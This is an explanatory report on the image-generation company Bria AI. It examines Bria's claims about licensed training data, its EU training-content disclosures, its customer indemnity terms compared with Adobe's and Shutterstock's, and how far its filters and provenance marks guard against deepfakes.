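# Bria AI's claim to be responsible, commercially safe generative AI, and the copyright debate

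## What does Bria mean by "responsible" AI, and is all its training data licensed?

Bria is an Israeli company that makes AI models for generating and editing pictures and sells them to other businesses. It was founded in 2020 and is based in Tel Aviv, according to a company profile by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Co-founder Yair Adato is chief executive. Bria aims at advertising agencies, retailers and creative studios, which can send requests to its servers or license the source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it produces) and run the models themselves. In March 2025, when Bria raised $40 million and brought its total funding to about $65 million, Adato said it had 40 customers (CCStartup, *Bria lands new funding for AI models trained on licensed data*, 2025). Its latest known backer is Bright Pixel Capital, which joined that round in September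 2025 (Chowdhry, *Bria*, 2025).

Bria uses "responsible" to cover many things, including energy use and diversity, but it mainly sells protection from copyright trouble. Bria's *Legally Safe AI Image Generation*, a guide for corporate buyers, separates two risks. Input risk comes from training. If a developer copied pictures without permission, their owners may sue over the copying, and customers can also face legal trouble, depending on their contracts. Output risk comes from the generated pictures, which may too closely resemble a protected character, a logo or a real person's face, whatever the developer trained on. Bria addresses input risk with a licensed-data model, one whose developer had permission from the rightsholders or their agents to train on the data it used. It also offers an indemnity, a contractual promise to defend customers against certain legal claims and pay the resulting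 costs.

### How an image generator is built

The "model" that customers refer to is usually three models joined together. The text encoder turns a written prompt into numbers that the rest of the system can use. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, compresses pictures into a numerical form and turns that form back into pictures. The image model sits between them and does the generating.

In training, the VAE compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers, and the developer adds random noise to the grid. The image model receives the noisy grid and the text encoder's translation of the picture's caption, and learns to remove the noise. After training on enough pictures, it can start with pure noise and work towards a grid that fits the words. The VAE then expands that grid into the picture the customer sees.

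A developer can train all three parts, or take the text encoder and the VAE from someone else and keep them "frozen", meaning that their weights don't change while the image model is trained. The image model still depends on both, because it receives captions only as the encoder represents them and its output reaches customers only through the VAE. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies for licensed training, notes in *Updating our individual model certification* that developers often train these parts on different data and take some of them from third parties. Whether the training data was licensed can therefore have a different answer for each part.

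### What Bria promises

In its accountability framework, Bria says it uses only data that partners have opted in to share, under licences that explicitly permit training generative AI. It rules out synthetic training data, which is made by AI, and scraping, the automatic copying of material from websites, usually without asking the rightsholders. It also rejects one-time licence fees in favour of recurring payments based on the use of each supplier's material. Customers may not mass-produce images to compete with the suppliers, or use Bria's output to train another model that would escape the payment scheme.

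Adato compares the scheme to a music streaming service that pays artists whenever someone plays a song. Bria's *Licensed training catalog* turns the comparison into a business argument that scrapers will run short of good material, because the best of it is behind paywalls and its makers are hostile, while suppliers who earn from use will keep supplying. The argument is reasonable, but the analogy is loose on how payments are calculated. A streaming service can count plays, whereas Bria has to estimate how often a generator "used" a photograph because nobody can count it.

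### From licence to payment

Bria says it has contracts with more than 30 suppliers, which it describes as professional data partners and image banks. Bria's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a set of disclosures under the EU's AI Act, says each supplier must warrant that it has the right to license the pictures for AI training, that humans made them, that they infringe nobody's rights, that they show no public figures or copyrighted characters, and that identifiable people have signed releases. Bria says it verifies the agreements and audits suppliers periodically. A warranty lets Bria hold the supplier responsible if a picture turns out to have rights problems, but it doesn't establish that the picture has none.

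Each accepted picture then goes into a catalogue under a unique identifier that links it to its source, creator and licence terms. Bria strips names and other identifying metadata from the training data, but the catalogue keeps these links.

When a customer generates an image, Bria's patented attribution technology estimates which suppliers' images most influenced it. The software converts the output into a vector, a list of numbers that Bria says nobody can use to rebuild the source material. It then scores catalogued works by how strongly they shaped particular concepts in the output, and works above a relevance threshold earn money. An unusual picture that influenced the result earns more, while revenue for common subjects is split among many contributors. Bria requires attribution from every customer, including those who have trained the model further on their own pictures.

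Bria's public description gives no accuracy figures for these scores, and accuracy is difficult because training blends hundreds of millions of pictures into one set of weights. If the software works by finding catalogue pictures that resemble the output, it could credit pictures that had little influence on it. Bria's statements about dilution are also hard to reconcile. It tells suppliers on its catalogue page that growth in the catalogue does not dilute their earnings, but says in its framework that it avoids data that would "only dilute the attribution to existing partners". If pictures of common subjects share revenue, adding another million beach photographs should reduce some suppliers' shares.

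Bria gives no rate per image, percentage of revenue, threshold or total paid to date. Its payments go to the supplier first, and the photographer's share depends on that supplier's contract. Alamy's *Ethical AI Image Initiative* told the stock library's contributors that they would receive a commission on each generated image sold, starting once customers used the images commercially, and promised to explain the mechanism later. Schonauer (2026), in *Industry News*, later reported that a new tier system at Alamy would cut many contributors' commission from 40%. That change applies to Alamy's business in general and does not show what share of Bria's payments Alamy passes on.

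### Did the photographers agree?

The term "opt-in" is also most open to question in Alamy's case, because it did not ask its photographers afresh whether Bria could train on their work. It supplied a collection called "Novel Use", made up of pictures whose owners had joined a programme for experimental uses, and told contributors that its existing terms covered the deal. Getty Images and Envato, two other picture suppliers, submitted similar collections.

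Some contributors learned of this after the fact. In December 2023 Greenberg (2023), in *Can our online images be used to develop AI engines*, asked fellow photographers on Alamy's forum whether anyone had received compensation, "even if pennies per person". Another contributor replied that only members of Novel Use would, and that she did not intend to rejoin. A third had quit the programme over it, while a fourth had stayed in and reported a single Novel Use licence since 2009. These few posts are not a representative sample, and nobody in the thread said that Alamy had broken its terms. But a photographer who ticked a box for experimental uses in 2009 can hardly have had image generators in mind, and leaving the programme does not undo training already done.

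Bria says that its contracts expressly authorise generative AI training and that its licensors have warranted their authority to grant it. The opt-in it describes comes from the partner. Fairly Trained accepts this arrangement for its own certificate because, as it explains in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, a company that licenses data at all is doing something importantly different from one that scrapes it and claims a legal exception. It adds that it does not mean to end the debate over what creators' consent should look like. Both points seem to apply to Bria too. The agency agreed to AI training, but in at least one case the photographers had given their consent earlier and in much vaguer terms.

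### What changed between the EU summaries

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Bria has also signed the GPAI Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code for such providers. It first published a summary for its model Bria 3.2 in September 2025 (Bria, *EU AI Act*, 2025) and updated it in January 2026 (Bria, *EU AI Act*, 2026). Both versions list 479 million "fully licensed images" and up to 19.2 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text. Both have "N/A" under "Model dependencies".

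On 2 August 2026, Bria issued a new version of its summary for Bria 3.2 and a first summary for its newer model family, FIBO. Enforcement of the summary rule began the same day, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. By then, FIBO had been on the EU market for about nine months. The entry under dependencies was now much longer.

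Bria 3.2 contains two frozen components that Bria did not train. Its text encoder is T5, which Google trained on a cleaned-up portion of Common Crawl, a collection of text copied from the web. Bria describes the VAE as "open-source" without naming it or its maker, although it promises in the copyright policy it issued that day to identify every such component. FIBO's text encoder is SmolLM3-3B, which the AI company Hugging Face trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and reasoning data, more than ninety times the text in FIBO's own captions. FIBO's VAE is Wan2.2-VAE, from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which has published no summary of its training content. Bria says that all this data is outside its licensing programme and that it "makes no representation as to its provenance".

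The captions also came from outside Bria, as the company had disclosed from the start. Third-party AI models, which Bria does not name, generated up to 120 billion tokens of captions for FIBO's licensed pictures, or about 250 tokens per picture on average. Under the AI Office's instructions, captions that enrich a dataset do not count as synthetic data in the summary, so Bria can answer "No" to the question about synthetic training data. But the captions are synthetic in the ordinary sense, and the image model learned from them what its pictures show.

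Bria rewrote its copyright policy at the same time, and the edits are telling.

| Subject | Policy as reissued in January 2026 | Policy of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the licensing claim covers | "all of our models are trained only on fully licensed training data" | "the model weights Bria trains are trained only on fully licensed training data" |
| Effect of not crawling the web | "eliminates risks associated with unlicensed content" | "substantially reduces the copyright risk associated with unlicensed training content" |
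| Synthetic data | "No synthetic data is used for training our models" | "does not train its models on synthetic data generated for that purpose" |

Bria's defence has some merit. It says the disclosure is voluntary because neither model is a modified version of another company's general-purpose model, which would make "N/A" a correct answer on the form. It uses the components unmodified, after checking that their licences allow commercial use. It could not have applied its supplier checks to them, because those checks rely on warranties, which open-source licences typically disclaim entirely. Bria now says its licensing claim concerns the weights it trains.

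T5 and SmolLM3-3B were trained on text, so photographers have little to complain about in either. The writers of that web text have more reason to object, because Bria has no licence from them and paid them nothing. The VAE is more awkward for a company that sells licensed pictures, because it was trained on pictures and Bria does not know whose. A VAE doesn't determine what an image depicts, so it is probably a poor route for copying a particular photograph into an output. But Bria's framework also promises never to "commingle responsibly procured data with unethically procured data", and Bria can't vouch for that across a whole generator when it doesn't know what two of the three parts were trained on.

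"100% licensed" can accurately mean only that every picture Bria used to train its own weights came from a supplier who had warranted the right to license it. The claim would be inaccurate if it meant that the whole generator learned only from licensed material, or that each photographer agreed to AI training. Even the narrower claim relies on Bria's own account, because the European Open Source AI Index, which records how open AI models are, found no publicly available data sources for Bria 3.2, and Bria names no supplier in its EU summaries.

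Bria's marketing had long made the broader claim that all its training data was licensed. Its investor Intel Capital's *Bria Secures $40M in Series B to Drive Fair Gen AI Usage* (2025) described a platform "built on 100% licensed data", and PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025) repeated the company's claim that it had trained its latest model exclusively on fully licensed data. In July 2026, a few weeks before the disclosure, Bria's buyer's guide still described the FIBO models as trained on "100% licensed data", and its catalogue page used the phrase "No gray areas". Neither included the qualification that Bria has since added to its policy. The narrower wording is confirmed only in the legal documents, and the July pages are too early to show whether Bria changed its marketing as well.

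### Outside checks

Fairly Trained certified Bria in 2024, and Scientific American's *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright* named it among the first nine companies to obtain the certificate. The certificate must be renewed every year, and by December 2025 Bria was missing from Fairly Trained's published list of certified companies. The reason is unclear. The list also lacks Jen and Kits AI, two music companies whose individual models Fairly Trained had certified, so a company's absence could reflect a lapsed fee, a failed review or just an incomplete page. The 2024 certificate therefore doesn't establish that Bria is still certified.

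Fairly Trained's rules bear on the August disclosure. Under its *Licensed Model Certification*, a developer's training data must be licensed, openly licensed, in the public domain or its own, and "any third-party or open models you use must adhere to the same requirements". The requirements also apply to models that generate synthetic data. If the rules are read literally, a generator that includes T5 would be hard to certify as a whole, since Google trained T5 on crawled web text. Fairly Trained also certifies individual models if the company tells users which parts of its system the certificate covers. Bria's image model might qualify that way, though the AI-written captions could raise a separate question.

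The AI Accountability Lab, which archived Bria's summaries, also graded them, using the method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). In March 2026 it gave the January summary a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness (AI Accountability Lab, *Bria 3.2*, 2026). It faulted the summary for lacking a version number, contact details for the company and information about the languages in the data, but did not object to the "N/A" under dependencies. By December 2026 Bria 3.2 and FIBO both had a B+ and an A+, well ahead of Adobe's image generator Firefly (C+ and B+) and Midjourney's (D and D+). The lab also listed a later model, FIBO 1.5, among those that need a summary but for which it could find none.

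These good marks reflect how well Bria filled in the form. The lab itself notes that a provider reporting only licensed data has relatively little to disclose under the EU template, and its graders assess the document without inspecting the contracts behind it. A photographer cannot tell from Bria's A+ summary whether their pictures are among the 479 million.

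## What does Bria's indemnity cover, and what does it leave out?

Like photographers, businesses that buy from Bria can't inspect its supplier contracts. They have to rely on Bria's promise to deal with any legal trouble, and the value of that promise depends on their contract with Bria. Bria's main contract for businesses is its Enterprise General Terms and Conditions. The version online in August 2025 contains a warranty and two indemnities about infringement. The wording of the indemnities and liability limits is the same as in the June 2024 version (Bria, 2024). Individual customers may have different terms, because a signed order can change any clause and Bria can require revised terms before it accepts a new order.

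### A warranty and two indemnities

Bria warrants that its products and their output do not infringe anyone's copyright, patent, trademark or similar right, or violate anyone's privacy. A customer could sue for breach if that proved false. But the contract makes the indemnities the customer's only remedy for the third-party claims they cover, so the warranty probably adds little once a third party has sued.

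The product indemnity covers claims against what the customer licensed, including the software, the online service and the model weights. If someone alleges that the product infringes a patent or copyright, for example, Bria will defend the customer. If Bria can't resolve the claim, it may modify or replace the product, or end the licence and refund the fees. It won't pay for use that continues after it has told the customer to stop.

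The training-data and output indemnity matters most to someone publishing pictures. Bria promises to defend the customer against claims that "any training data used to train any Product", or any output, infringes copyright, trademarks or other proprietary rights. The indemnity also covers privacy and the right of publicity, which is a person's control over commercial use of their name or face.

Both indemnities cover claims that third parties bring against the customer, so they don't help a retailer whose competitor publishes a nearly identical picture. Bria transfers whatever rights it has in an output, "if any", and warns that other customers may generate something similar.

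### How much Bria would pay

The training-data and output indemnity has no monetary cap. The contract limits most other liability, for either side, to direct damages no greater than the fees the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident. The product indemnity apparently falls under this limit, since the clause on uncapped obligations lists the training-data and output indemnity by number but not the product indemnity. A separate clause rules out indirect and punitive damages, lost profits and business interruption, even where there is no cap.

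Suppose an advertising agency pays Bria $60,000 a year, and a photographer sues the agency because a generated picture copied hers and wins $400,000. If the agency had met all the indemnity's conditions, Bria would defend the case and pay the full $400,000. It would not cover the profit the agency lost when it had to withdraw the campaign.

Suppose a software company sued instead, because Bria's software infringed its patent. Bria would apparently owe at most $60,000, and the agency would have to pay the other $340,000. An agency that had signed up only a few months before the suit might recover less, because the limit depends on what it had already paid. The contract also leaves unclear whether Bria's legal costs would count toward the $60,000.

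It is less clear which indemnity covers a copyright claim over the model itself. A claimant could argue that the weights are an unlawful copy of the pictures used in training. That claim would concern both the product, which includes the weights, and the training data. The agency would want the uncapped indemnity to apply, and Bria would have reason to prefer the capped one. The contract has no rule for a claim that fits both, even though Bria sells its indemnity mainly as protection from training disputes.

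### Conditions and ordinary uses

Bria has to defend a claim only if the customer notifies Bria promptly in writing and lets it control the defence and any settlement. The customer must also give whatever help Bria requests, though Bria will reimburse reasonable expenses. Control of the settlement could matter to a customer with a reputation to protect, since Bria might prefer to settle cheaply than to fight at length over whether the customer did anything wrong.

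The indemnity also requires the customer to have used the product in accordance with the agreement, which includes Bria's content guidelines. Another clause forbids any use of the product that violates copyright or trademark law. If an output infringes copyright, Bria could argue that generating it was a forbidden use, and the indemnity would then fail in the cases it is meant to cover. A court would probably reject a reading that makes the indemnity worthless, but a careful buyer would have the clause fixed before signing.

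Customers who run the models on their own machines generally must also run Bria's attribution agent, software that logs usage so that Bria can pay its suppliers. Bria's *Program Pricing* tells customers that they must run it "to ensure liability". Customers who only send requests to Bria's servers don't need to install it.

The broadest exclusion concerns changes made by the customer. Bria can refuse a claim that arises because the customer modified the product or output, or combined it with the customer's own content, product or service. It can do so only if the claim would not have arisen otherwise. In ordinary use, the result depends on what the claimant is complaining about:

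| What the customer does | Claim the indemnity should cover | Claim Bria can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Adds its logo to a generated beach scene | A photographer alleges that the scene copies her picture | A competitor alleges that the logo infringes its trademark |
| Uploads a product photo and has Bria replace the background | An artist alleges that the new background copies his work | The photo's owner alleges that the customer had no right to use it |
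| Fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own pictures | A claimant objects to an output that the original model would also have produced | A claimant alleges that the output copies a picture the customer supplied |

In the cases in the right-hand column, the customer may have to defend Bria as well as itself. Under the contract, the customer also indemnifies Bria against claims about the customer's own products, content and training data, and that indemnity has no cap either. A small agency that uploads a photo it had no right to use could therefore owe Bria far more than it paid in fees.

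Fine-tuning is the hardest case to resolve afterwards, because the extra training changes the weights and someone has to establish what the original model would have produced. An agency that keeps the prompt, the settings and an unmodified copy of the model can at least test this. Bria is stricter in its description of its safety architecture, where it says it "does not indemnify retrained or fine-tuned models using non-licensed data". That would remove protection from the whole model, while the contract excludes only claims that the change caused. The contract prevails over conflicting documents, so its narrower exclusion should apply unless the customer's order has different terms.

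### The parts Bria did not train

The contract doesn't make clear whether the training-data indemnity extends to the text encoders and VAEs that Bria took from other companies. If the owner of a picture used to train FIBO's VAE sued one of Bria's customers, the indemnity may or may not apply.

The wording favours the customer. It refers to "any" training data and "any" product, without limiting either to what Bria licensed or trained. The contract defines the product to include "machine-learning based assemblies" made up of learnt weights, and the VAE is part of such an assembly. Bria can also indemnify customers against a risk without knowing how large it is.

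Bria could counter that Alibaba's team used its data to train a component, which is different from training Bria's product. Bria could also cite the narrower licensing claim in its August 2026 copyright policy, but the policy does not amend the customer's contract, which takes precedence if the two conflict. The customer's reading seems stronger, but the text is unclear. One sentence in the order naming the outside components would resolve this.

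Bria has a financial reason to resist that sentence. If one of its licensed pictures leads to a claim, Bria may be able to recover money from the supplier, but it has no warranty for the outside components.

### Which customers have the protection

Bria's advertising is much simpler than its contracts. Bria described its platform as "completely risk-free" in a listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, and its buyer's guide promises "full indemnity against IP and privacy infringement". *Enterprise-Grade Safety and Transparency by Design*, part of Bria's technical documentation, promises full copyright indemnity for all outputs, but "for enterprise customers only".

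Bria's *Legal Lobby* web page shows which contract applies to each plan. On 1 December 2026, it listed the enterprise terms for the Ultimate plan for developers, the Pro and Enterprise plans of Bria's web application, and companies that license the models. Free and Starter customers had a different contract with "limited warranties and liability" and no support. Pilot customers could evaluate the products for up to 90 days but could not publish the output or use it commercially. Free copies of Bria models on the sharing site Hugging Face came with Bria's separate licence for non-commercial use.

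The plan names don't match those on the price list. In February 2026 Bria offered a pay-as-you-go Development plan with an indemnity "up to a defined limit specified in your agreement", and promised unlimited liability to Business and Enterprise customers. The price list doesn't give the limit for Development customers. If that limit followed the 12-month formula in the enterprise terms, a developer who had generated 10,000 FIBO images at four cents each would be covered for up to $400.

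Bria Create, the company's platform for making visual content, offers other companies' models alongside Bria's own, but Bria's indemnity there covers only its own models and output "generated solely by them". A designer who generates a picture with FIBO and then alters it with another company's model has probably lost Bria's protection for the result. Use of the other model is subject to its provider's terms, so a business would have to check those to learn whether any indemnity covers the picture.

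### Adobe and Shutterstock

Other companies also offer indemnities for AI pictures. The closest comparison is with Adobe, which also markets its image generator, Firefly, as safe for commercial use. Under terms from Adobe (2026) that took effect in April, eligible customers on two of its business plans are indemnified for Firefly output up to $10,000 per picture or per claim. A chart of business plans from Adobe (2026), issued the same month, lists a limit of $3 million or twice the customer's fees, whichever is greater, for large organisations with a negotiated enterprise agreement.

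An Adobe customer on the standard terms would receive $10,000 toward the $400,000 judgment over an output. An Adobe or Bria customer with an enterprise agreement could recover the full amount.

Bria's wording is more generous in other respects. Adobe's standard terms exclude claims that arise from any modification of the output or from the context of its use, without Bria's express test of whether the claim would have arisen anyway. For its marketing software, Adobe (2025) covers only "unmodified" output. Adobe's standard indemnity applies only to claims made while the agreement is in force, whereas Bria's has no such time limit and most of Bria's contract survives termination. This could be an advantage, because an advertisement can attract a complaint long after the agency has cancelled its subscription.

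Adobe is more forgiving than Bria about late notice. Late notice releases Adobe only to the extent that the delay harmed its position, while Bria's contract makes prompt notice a condition with no such limit. The two companies treat customers' own material similarly. Adobe's *PSLT* (2025), a set of licensing terms for Adobe Express, excludes output based on an uploaded picture if the picture alone would have caused the claim. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) for custom models treats the customer's training pictures as customer input under the Firefly indemnity.

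Adobe indemnifies some customers for output from models it didn't build, which Bria Create does not do. Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) for partner models covers unmodified output from a list of outside models if the customer's product includes the supplement. The indemnity covers copyright and patent claims but excludes trademark claims over commercial use, so it is narrower than Bria's indemnity for its own models.

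Shutterstock, the stock-picture company, offered enterprise customers full indemnification for AI images in 2023, with a human review each time a customer requested it (Shutterstock, 2023). In June 2026 it was still advertising indemnification "backed by human review", for a platform offering several AI models (Shutterstock, 2026). The announcement doesn't state a cap or list exclusions, so we can't tell from it whether the protection is broader than Bria's. A reviewer may spot a famous logo before publication, but human review would be slow for a retailer generating thousands of product pictures through software.

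Conditions like Bria's are normal in this market. Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* warns that a vendor may require the customer to have sufficient rights in its input data and to give the model specified instructions against infringement. It still rates such an indemnity as "significantly better" than the terms of open models, several of which come with no indemnity. That assessment seems right for Bria's enterprise customers.

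### Could Bria pay a large claim?

Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the company can pay. Bria has raised about $65 million and has presumably spent some of it, but it could probably cover one $400,000 judgment.

Bria's models were all trained on the same collection of pictures, so a defect in one large supplier's rights could lead to claims against many customers at once, while Bria was also defending itself. An indemnity of up to $3 million from a company as large as Adobe might then be worth more than an unlimited one from Bria.

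Insurance would help, but the enterprise terms don't require Bria to carry any. A large buyer could ask for proof of insurance, check that the policy covers AI-related copyright claims, and require that coverage in its order. It could also ask whether any customer has used the indemnity and what Bria paid, because Bria's buyer's guide and safety pages give no example of a customer it has defended.

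## How far do Bria's safeguards prevent deepfakes and harmful images?

Bria tries to prevent harmful pictures, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. It keeps some material out of training, checks prompts and pictures during generation, and marks the results as AI-made. These safeguards should work best against someone who types a celebrity's name into Bria's online service. They do much less against someone who has a photograph of the victim, and customers who run the models on their own machines have to supply most of the checks themselves.

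### What Bria keeps out of training

Suppliers must leave out public figures and fictional characters, and Bria says it also keeps nudity and violence out of training. It says its own software filters incoming pictures for harmful material. Ordinary people appear in the training pictures, but without their names.

This makes it hard to request a known person by name. An image model learns to connect a name with a face from captioned photographs, such as thousands of pictures of an actor labelled with his name. Bria's image model should have had no such pairs to learn from. The text encoder may still represent the name usefully, since its makers trained it on web text that mentions many famous people, but it learned from words alone. It might convey that the prompt concerns an elderly politician, and the image model would then draw some elderly man in a suit.

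Nobody can turn this protection off with a setting, and it comes with the weights wherever a customer runs them. But it is incomplete, because some famous faces have probably slipped into the 479 million pictures, although a model usually needs many examples of a face to reproduce it. Bria's current service also uses another AI model to expand each prompt into a detailed description before generating the image, according to *Generate Image*, a page of Bria's technical documentation. If that model knows what a celebrity looks like, its description could include the person's age, hair and clothing, which would probably produce a resemblance rather than a convincing fake.

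Bria's claims about this layer have become more modest. In a brochure that was online in September 2024, Bria promised that outputs "never contain public figures or trademarks". A year later it called it "highly improbable" that even specific prompts would produce recognisable individuals. The August 2026 version of its copyright policy omits that phrase and says only that the lack of training data makes it "impractical" to generate public figures, which seems about right for text prompts.

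### When the user supplies the face

An editing model receives a picture along with the instruction. The face comes from that picture, so it no longer matters whether the person appeared in the training data, and private individuals are as exposed to deepfakes as celebrities.

Much of Bria's business is editing. Bria's *Image Editing API Reference* lists functions for replacing backgrounds, adding objects, changing the lighting and altering a picture from written instructions. A clothing retailer might photograph a model once, then show her on a beach and in a city street, and it would need her face to look the same in both, so Bria has worked on keeping faces consistent. In July 2026 it updated FIBO Edit, a photo editor whose weights anyone can download for non-commercial use after filling in a form. Bria (2026) lists "preserving the identity of the person" among the improvements, but this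 would also make a false scene more convincing.

An older Bria add-on restyles portraits while keeping the subject recognisable. On its download page, Bria says the add-on provides "harmful content mitigation" because the training data contains no public figures or harmful content. That reasoning fails because the add-on is designed to work on faces that users supply.

Fine-tuning weakens the training layer in a different way, because it lets customers add back what Bria left out. Bria's *Overview* of its customisation service says that a customer can train a model on up to 200 of its own pictures. One option is to create a character, photographic or illustrated, that keeps the same identity in different poses and situations. This suits a brand mascot, but the model can also learn a particular person's face, because the customer chooses the pictures and can edit the captions that Bria's service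 writes for them. According to the documentation, screening of the uploaded pictures is optional and checks for inappropriate content, not for evidence of the person's consent.

Under the enterprise terms online in August 2025, Bria does not allow customers' content to include "any personal data". EU law generally treats a recognisable photograph of a living person as personal data, so a strict reading of the clause would bar customers from uploading portraits to the portrait feature that Bria sells them. A requirement to obtain the subject's consent would protect people better, and customers could follow it while still using the feature.

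### What the filters look for

During generation, Bria can check the prompt, any uploaded picture and the result. The prompt filter uses a blocklist rather than AI, so it can miss a harmful request that contains none of the listed terms. The picture filters cover pornography and gore, and Bria's *Content Moderation* also lists weapons, corpses, hate symbols and offensive gestures, as well as swimwear, smoking, alcohol, casino games and kissing on the lips. If a picture fails, the customer normally receives an error message instead.

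None of the listed categories concerns who is in the picture. The filters could stop many sexual deepfakes, but a fake photograph of a politician accepting an envelope of cash contains no nudity, weapon or extremist flag for them to detect. Bria's safeguards against other deepfakes made from an uploaded photograph are its contract and the marking of outputs.

The wide list of filtered categories also gives some customers a reason to turn the filters off. The current service has a single on-off setting for screening finished pictures, so customers can't choose which categories to filter. If the published list still applies, a swimwear retailer would have to turn off all of this screening, including the check for hate symbols, to generate its catalogue.

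Bria doesn't block prompts that mention brands or famous people. Its documentation gives the example "a Nike sneaker on a reflective white surface" and shows Bria's result beside those of five unnamed competitors. Bria says its output for such a prompt may be unrelated to the request or differ significantly from it, because the model never trained on the brand. The customer may also receive a warning that the prompt could contain protected content and that "certain elements may be omitted or altered". The warning doesn't establish that the image is safe, and a single example chosen by Bria can't show how often logos appear in the output.

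In its August 2026 policy, Bria says it regularly tests its safeguards, but it gives no results. A buyer would want to know how often the filters miss harmful images, with separate figures for text prompts and uploaded photographs, because the training layer helps only with text prompts. Bria advertises "zero-risk AI implementation" in its documentation, but its contract includes the more believable statement that no technology can guarantee 100% effectiveness, which customers must acknowledge.

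### Optional or mandatory?

Bria has described the same kind of filter as both "opt-in" and "mandatory". Most of the contradiction arises because the statements refer to different products.

The opt-in description, still online in May 2026, matches an older version of Bria's API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to Bria's servers. In that version, image screening was off unless the customer turned it on. In the current image-generation API, as documented on 2 December 2026, the checks on prompts, uploads and results are on by default. The warning about brands and famous people is now off by default, so a customer who keeps the default settings gets neither a block nor a warning for the Nike prompt.

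| How the customer uses Bria | Content filters | Warning about brands and famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Older API | Off unless the customer turns picture screening on | Part of the response, according to the documentation |
| Current image-generation API | On unless the customer turns them off | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| Weights on the customer's own machines | The customer must provide them | Not described as part of the weights |

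The word "mandatory" comes from a page where Bria says customers can modify the API's safety protocols only with written approval. This seems to conflict with the API documentation, which presents each filter as an optional setting and doesn't mention approval. The enterprise contract also lets customers turn filters for adult content and violence on or off through the API. Bria may restrict the settings internally for some accounts, so a buyer would need to ask which description applies to its own. Resellers can also set their own defaults. Runware, for example, screens both prompts and pictures unless the user changes the settings.

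Bria says on the same page that when customers run the weights themselves, safety measures "must be implemented at the deployment level". The customer is responsible for filtering and for reviewing the output. Yet Bria says in its August 2026 policy that its protective measures, including content filtering and real-time monitoring of outputs, also "apply consistently" to on-premises use. Both statements could be true only if every such customer built the filters Bria expects. The first is more plausible, because a customer who has the weights and the code can decide what runs alongside them.

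### The bans, and who enforces them

Bria relies on its content guidelines to cover what its technical controls don't prevent. The version from Bria (2024) forbids customers to impersonate another person, or to make images that they know, or should know, would be deceptive under consumer law, pornographic, defamatory, harassing or hateful. Customers also may not use images to state or imply endorsement of a political party or "other opinion-based movements". This ban is broad enough to cover a party's own campaign poster, even if it shows no fake person. Bria's accountability framework also prohibits intentional disinformation, non-consensual replicas of people, harm to minors and attempts to get round safety features.

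Customers who build Bria into their own products must put these guidelines, or similar ones, into their terms for users. So the owner of a design app that runs on Bria is the first party responsible for policing the app's users. Bria can end the contract over a serious breach, after giving the customer 30 days to fix it if it can be fixed. A customer may also lose its indemnity over a breach.

Breaches are harder to find because, under the contract, Bria doesn't store prompts, uploads or results unless a product's documentation says otherwise. This protects customers' privacy but leaves little to inspect when someone complains months later. If customers run the models on their own machines, Bria can send a third party to audit their records. The attribution agent also logs usage there, but a count of generated images doesn't show whether any were deepfakes. Bria says it audits outputs and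 has procedures for responding to incidents, but it doesn't disclose in its policy or framework how many audits it has carried out or whether it has ever cut off a customer for misuse.

A contract also deters only people who have something to lose by breaking it. An advertising agency with a paid account has much more to lose than someone who has downloaded free weights under a false name.

### Marking what the models make

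Bria attaches C2PA Content Credentials to pictures its service generates or edits. These are a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from, including whether AI made it. Anyone can upload the file to a public verification website, which Bria says shows the picture's source and any editing history. A valid Bria signature is good evidence that the picture came from Bria, though the lack of a signature is not evidence that a picture is real.

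The record is stored in the file's metadata, not in the visible image, so it is easy to lose. Bria says in its accountability framework that marked content remains "trackable and detectable even if modified". But in its August 2026 policy, it concedes that the metadata can disappear when someone re-encodes or converts a file, or uses software that strips it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Bria says it is developing more durable marks, which suggests that the framework's promise was premature.

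Customers who run the software themselves must mark its output as the law requires, and no customer may remove Bria's marks. Someone making a deepfake to deceive people has a strong motive to ignore both rules.

The EU's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI to mark output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. Systems already on the EU market before that date had until 2 December to comply, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, and providers that fail to comply face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bria released FIBO in the EU in October 2025 and FIBO Edit in January 2026, so the grace period for services built on them at the time should have ended this month. Businesses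 that publish deepfakes must also tell viewers that the content is artificial, with lighter requirements for art, satire and fiction.

Content Credentials alone may not be enough. In May 2026, Bria's *Article 50 of the EU AI Act* (2026) advised customers that the marking must survive routine processing. The EU's draft code of practice, it explained, called for signed metadata, an invisible watermark in the pixels, and a log or fingerprint for tracing a picture that had lost its other marks. Bria offers provenance reports that might serve as the log. But in August, its policy named Content Credentials as the only mark it applies and said sturdier techniques were still in development. This doesn't establish a breach, because the code is voluntary and that version was a draft. Still, Bria had advised customers to look for a watermark that its own policy didn't list three months later.

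On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as systems that produce child sexual abuse material. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* traces these bans to the Digital Omnibus, the first major revision of how the EU implements the Act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban on intimate images covers both selling and using these systems, so a customer who switches off Bria's nudity filters and makes such an image from an uploaded photograph could also be liable.

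## Does licensed training matter if courts allow unlicensed training?

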